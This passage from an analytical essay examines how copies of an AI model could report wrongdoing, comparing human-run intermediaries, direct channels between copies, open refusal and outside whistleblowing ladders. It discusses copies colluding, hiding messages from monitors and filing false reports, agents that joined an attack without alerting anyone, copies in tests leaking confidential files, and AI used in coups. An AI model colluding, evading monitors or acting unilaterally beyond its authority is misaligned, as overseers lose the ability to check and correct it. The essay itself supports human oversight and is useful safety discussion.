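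Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove when even a strong intermediary can sustain only one outcome. After the players' payoffs are suitably rescaled, that outcome must have a higher total payoff than any other, and each player must be able to secure its share by playing its part, whatever the others do. In the example, overseers can meet both conditions by fining each silent copy more than 2 points. With a fine of 3, the total is 0 if both stay silent, 1 if only one informs and 2 if both do, and a copy that informs always gets at least 1 point. But overseers can fine only the silence they discover, and a fine has little effect on a copy that does not care about its own points.

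The office is a strong intermediary in this sense, because overseers can restrict, retrain or switch off a copy that ignores a decision. They can use this power to enforce restraint, but a dishonest overseer could also use it to hold the copies to a harmful plan.

### Measures against collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts human defences against collusion into sanctions, rewards for confessing, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggests an AI version of each. Several would suit the office. Sealed bids make it harder for a cartel to punish a member that undercuts it, and sealed reports would stop copies from checking what the others had told the overseers. Random audits make it harder to behave well only when watched. The people who train the agents for performance should not also set the thresholds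 for detecting collusion.

Rewards for confessing are harder to transfer to AI agents. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel it belonged to. A later penalty deters an AI agent less if somebody can easily reset or copy it. Agents might also file false reports against one another, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. Some may collude without any internal representation of collusion, and so have nothing to confess.

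Most of these measures are proposals, and the evidence Idowu and colleagues cite comes largely from simulated markets. In one experiment, by Chica and colleagues (2024), simple learning programs that set prices stopped colluding almost entirely as the penalty for pricing above the market average rose. An overseer can compare a price with an average, but has no similar benchmark for judging whether 500 copies were right to distrust the trial data.

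The measures can also interfere with one another. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication may stop an agent from reporting collusion it is part of. Any restriction on communication between copies must therefore still let each copy contact the overseers.

### Volume and emergencies

People could read all the reports if about one session in 10,000 produced one. A million sessions would then produce 100 reports, which would take one person less than two weeks to read at half an hour each. A company that runs a billion sessions would get 100,000 reports, and it could afford the roughly 25 people needed to read them in a year, even without grouping duplicates first.

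The quality of the reports is a bigger problem. Suppose ten of the million sessions contain serious wrongdoing and the copies report eight of them. The other 92 reports are false alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed eleven in a row may not read the twelfth carefully. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that copies should investigate before they report. In its example, a copy notices that somebody has removed three safety tests with the comment "remove flaky tests". The copy finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, so it does not file a report.

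A copy may also face an emergency that cannot wait for the people who run the channel to respond. If it runs a production line and learns that the next batch is contaminated, it should be able to stop the line and call somebody. Stopping costs money, but people can restart the line. Overseers can authorise steps like this in advance.

A general exception for emergencies would be dangerous, because the copy with the most alarming view of the situation would invoke it. When a copy declares an emergency, a person should therefore get involved sooner, but the copy should not gain more freedom to act alone. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* describes a similar policy for handling chatbot users who appear to be planning violence. Under that policy, a human reviews the case before the provider refers a credible, specific and imminent threat to the authorities.

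Some harm will still happen too fast for any office to stop. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents in July carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, and that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise its own models were responsible. An intermediary cannot replace automatic limits on what agents can reach, or a way for people to suspend all of them at once.

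### False reports and overseers who cannot follow

If someone plants a forged memo in the drug company's files, hundreds of copies could send sincere but mistaken reports. The office can catch this more easily than a vote could, because it can trace the reports to one document and phone the supposed author. It can also give fresh copies the same files without the memo. If they find nothing suspicious, the reports depended entirely on the memo.

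Employees could use the office to damage a colleague, and forgers could instead flood it with false alarms to bury a real one. Reviewers should therefore treat a report as a reason to investigate, never as proof. But Idowu and colleagues warn that verifying false reports could overwhelm such a system.

A more worrying possibility is that people will not understand what the copies are doing. Idowu and colleagues note that ordinary text checks may miss hidden messages. They add that overseers may struggle to tell a joint plan from a coincidence, because agents with the same training can act alike without coordinating.

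This objection applies more strongly to a logged direct channel than to an intermediary. Overseers who read a log have to detect a plan that the copies may be hiding, whereas a copy that reports to the office has to make a case that a person can check. If the reviewer cannot follow the case, the email stays unsent, which prevents a mistake when the copy is wrong but also blocks emails that should have been sent.

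The office also cannot rely only on comparing reports. Copies with a shared aim might all mislead it in the same way without communicating, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The office needs evidence from other sources, such as the trial's original paper records or an interview with the staff who collected the data.

An office also can't help if no copy writes to it. None of the agents in the July attack alerted a human. They had no obvious channel, and many copies in teams treat problems as somebody else's responsibility. Overseers would therefore have to provide the channel and make reporting an explicit part of the job, as safety was for the leads in *Aligning AI Teams*.

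### When the humans are wrong or corrupt

The hardest objection is that the people in charge may be the ones who faked the data. If they are, a copy that reports to them and then holds back warns them and gives them time to destroy the evidence.

History gives this objection some support. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their principle of conformity would have made the past better. Much progress came from people who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries and existing institutions. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on this concession. It cites as examples the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It also notes that an earlier version of the 2016 paper accepted that the principle might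 have required Galileo to obey the Church.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. Their examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. They add that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset other pressures that made people too deferential. According to the forum post, those pressures still exist, because people still conform, stay loyal to friends and fear punishment, and better ways of doing things are still hard to find.

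Whether copies defer too much or too little is therefore partly an empirical question, and there is evidence for both. In tests, some copies leaked confidential files that most copies of the same model left alone. In July, hundreds of copies joined an attack and none raised an alarm. Copies may be both too ready to act alone and too reluctant to warn anyone, and a good channel would have to correct both problems.

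The case for deference also assumes that everyone involved wants the common good. A commenter on the forum post argues that this assumption fails for the Pentagon Papers, since many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Ellsberg had first tried something like an intermediary, urging members of the Senate to make the papers public, but they failed to act.

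A copy has no reason to trust the verdict of corrupt overseers, but their corruption does not make its own judgment any better. It may still have misread the spreadsheet, and the other copies may have made the same mistake. Another commenter's advice, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", still applies as long as the copy can reach people other than the suspects.

The stakes could be far higher than in one drug trial. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could let a small group seize power. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. A leader who can replace them with obedient AI systems no longer needs their consent. The report also warns of systems with hidden loyalties and of a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

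A human-run intermediary would be useful to such a leader, because its reports would show which instructions make copies object and its messages would reach every copy. A direct channel between copies might help them resist, but it would also help copies that had wrongly concluded that a lawful government was staging a coup, or that wanted power for themselves. Outsiders could hardly tell these cases apart while they were happening.

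### Would open refusal be enough?

Copies can refuse without conferring. A coup that needs thousands of copies at once will stall if each one openly declines to help, as a massacre may stall when soldiers individually refuse to fire. Mutiny law treats an arranged refusal as far more serious than a lone one, but copies do not need to arrange theirs. If their shared training has taught them to refuse such orders, nearly all of them will refuse.

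Open refusal is much less effective when one copy's help is enough, because a leader can keep starting fresh copies until one agrees. The leader could then give thousands of other copies the instructions that persuaded that one. A leader who controls the weights could also retrain the model, so refusal may only give people outside time to notice.

People outside may never hear of a refusal. If a copy at the drug company declines to summarise the faked data, the managers can do the work themselves while patients keep taking the drug. If Ellsberg had only refused to work on the war, the papers would have remained secret. Refusal keeps a copy from taking part in the wrongdoing, but exposing it requires a channel the suspects do not control.

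### Channels to the outside

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose a ladder of authorised channels for AI systems that find wrongdoing by the organisation that made or deployed them. Level 0 is the organisation's own compliance office, level 1 an independent auditor and level 2 a regulator. A report counts as protected whistleblowing only if the system had legitimate access to the material, alleges serious wrongdoing, does not contradict reliable evidence, and uses the right level. In symbols, a report e through a channel at level ℓ follows the procedure if

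(ℓ = 0) or (e is urgent and ℓ is 1 or 2).

The institution can escalate a report to a higher level if level 0 fails. A disclosure through a reporting channel that breaches a duty of secrecy is unauthorised unless it meets the conditions.

At the drug company, a copy can go straight to the auditor if "urgent" covers cases in which the compliance office itself is under suspicion. Otherwise, its first report goes to the people under suspicion. Human whistleblowers in the European Union have more choice, since a 2019 directive requires both internal channels and external channels to a competent authority.

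Slavkovik and colleagues propose replacing the reporter's identity with a pseudonym and keeping the real one in a vault that only designated investigators can open. This protects a human employee from retaliation, but it protects a copy less, because even without knowing which session reported it, the company can retrain the model that all the sessions share. An outside body would have to watch for such retraining too, perhaps by occasionally staging a fraud and checking whether copies still report it.

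Adding outside channels protects against corruption but brings back some of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each outside body has a 10% chance of being under the suspects' influence and a 5% chance of acting wrongly on a mistaken report, all independently. Going from one body to three cuts the chance that all are under the suspects' influence from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance that at least one acts wrongly from 5% to 14%. Two or three bodies that must share what they know before going public would keep most of the protection. An auditor that wrongly opens a confidential inquiry also does much less harm than a newspaper that wrongly prints a story.

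Companies have reasons to resist reporting channels. *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes that outside reports could reveal sensitive information and bring unwarranted scrutiny, and that a company could quietly sabotage the channel. It suggests that regulation may be necessary. Slavkovik and colleagues add that attackers could exploit a reporting channel to extract secrets. They also point out that the law does not clearly protect engineers who build a system that reports their employer, or establish who is liable if the system makes a mistaken report.

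Hiding an investigation from its suspect creates another risk. A copy investigating its own user may need a workspace the user cannot see, and *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes sometimes hiding the copy's reasoning from the user too. Because a copy could also use a hidden workspace to plan misconduct, the proposal keeps both the workspace and the reasoning visible to monitors and to the people who review reports.

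Outsiders can also investigate without waiting for a copy to report. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Such investigations come too late to stop an email, but they could reveal that earlier reports to a company's internal channel had been ignored or buried.

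### What developers' policies allow

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude comes close to the human-run design. It gives high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development, as *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI) summarises it. Under it, Claude should not collude with other AIs, including its own copies, in unsafe behaviour, and should report such behaviour to the people it answers to.

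The constitution also allows open refusal. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* describes Claude as a "conscientious objector" that can refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic. The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation has traditionally been needed to seize power, and states that Claude should refuse to take part in such a seizure.

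Anthropic is more cautious about outside reporting. It accepts that unauthorised whistleblowing on severe misconduct could be justified in principle, after other options have failed. For now it asks Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may use a designated channel if someone with the authority to approve it has done so, and some models inside Anthropic have ways to escalate concerns. *AIs as Whistleblowers* also quotes the report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic recommends against giving its models powerful tools where they may see apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

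In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour and says it does not want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. But it also bars its models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, which rules out whistleblowing on their own initiative.

OpenAI's human employees have more options. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company asks them to report possible misconduct in good faith and to escalate AI safety concerns that discussion has not resolved. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes extending such policies to AI systems that work inside AI companies and training those systems to use the reporting channels.

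Human-run channels would be of little use to a copy at the drug company unless the company or a law had set one up for it. Without one, it could raise its concern with the people who gave it the work and refuse to continue. If those people had faked the data, it would have no approved way to tell anyone else.
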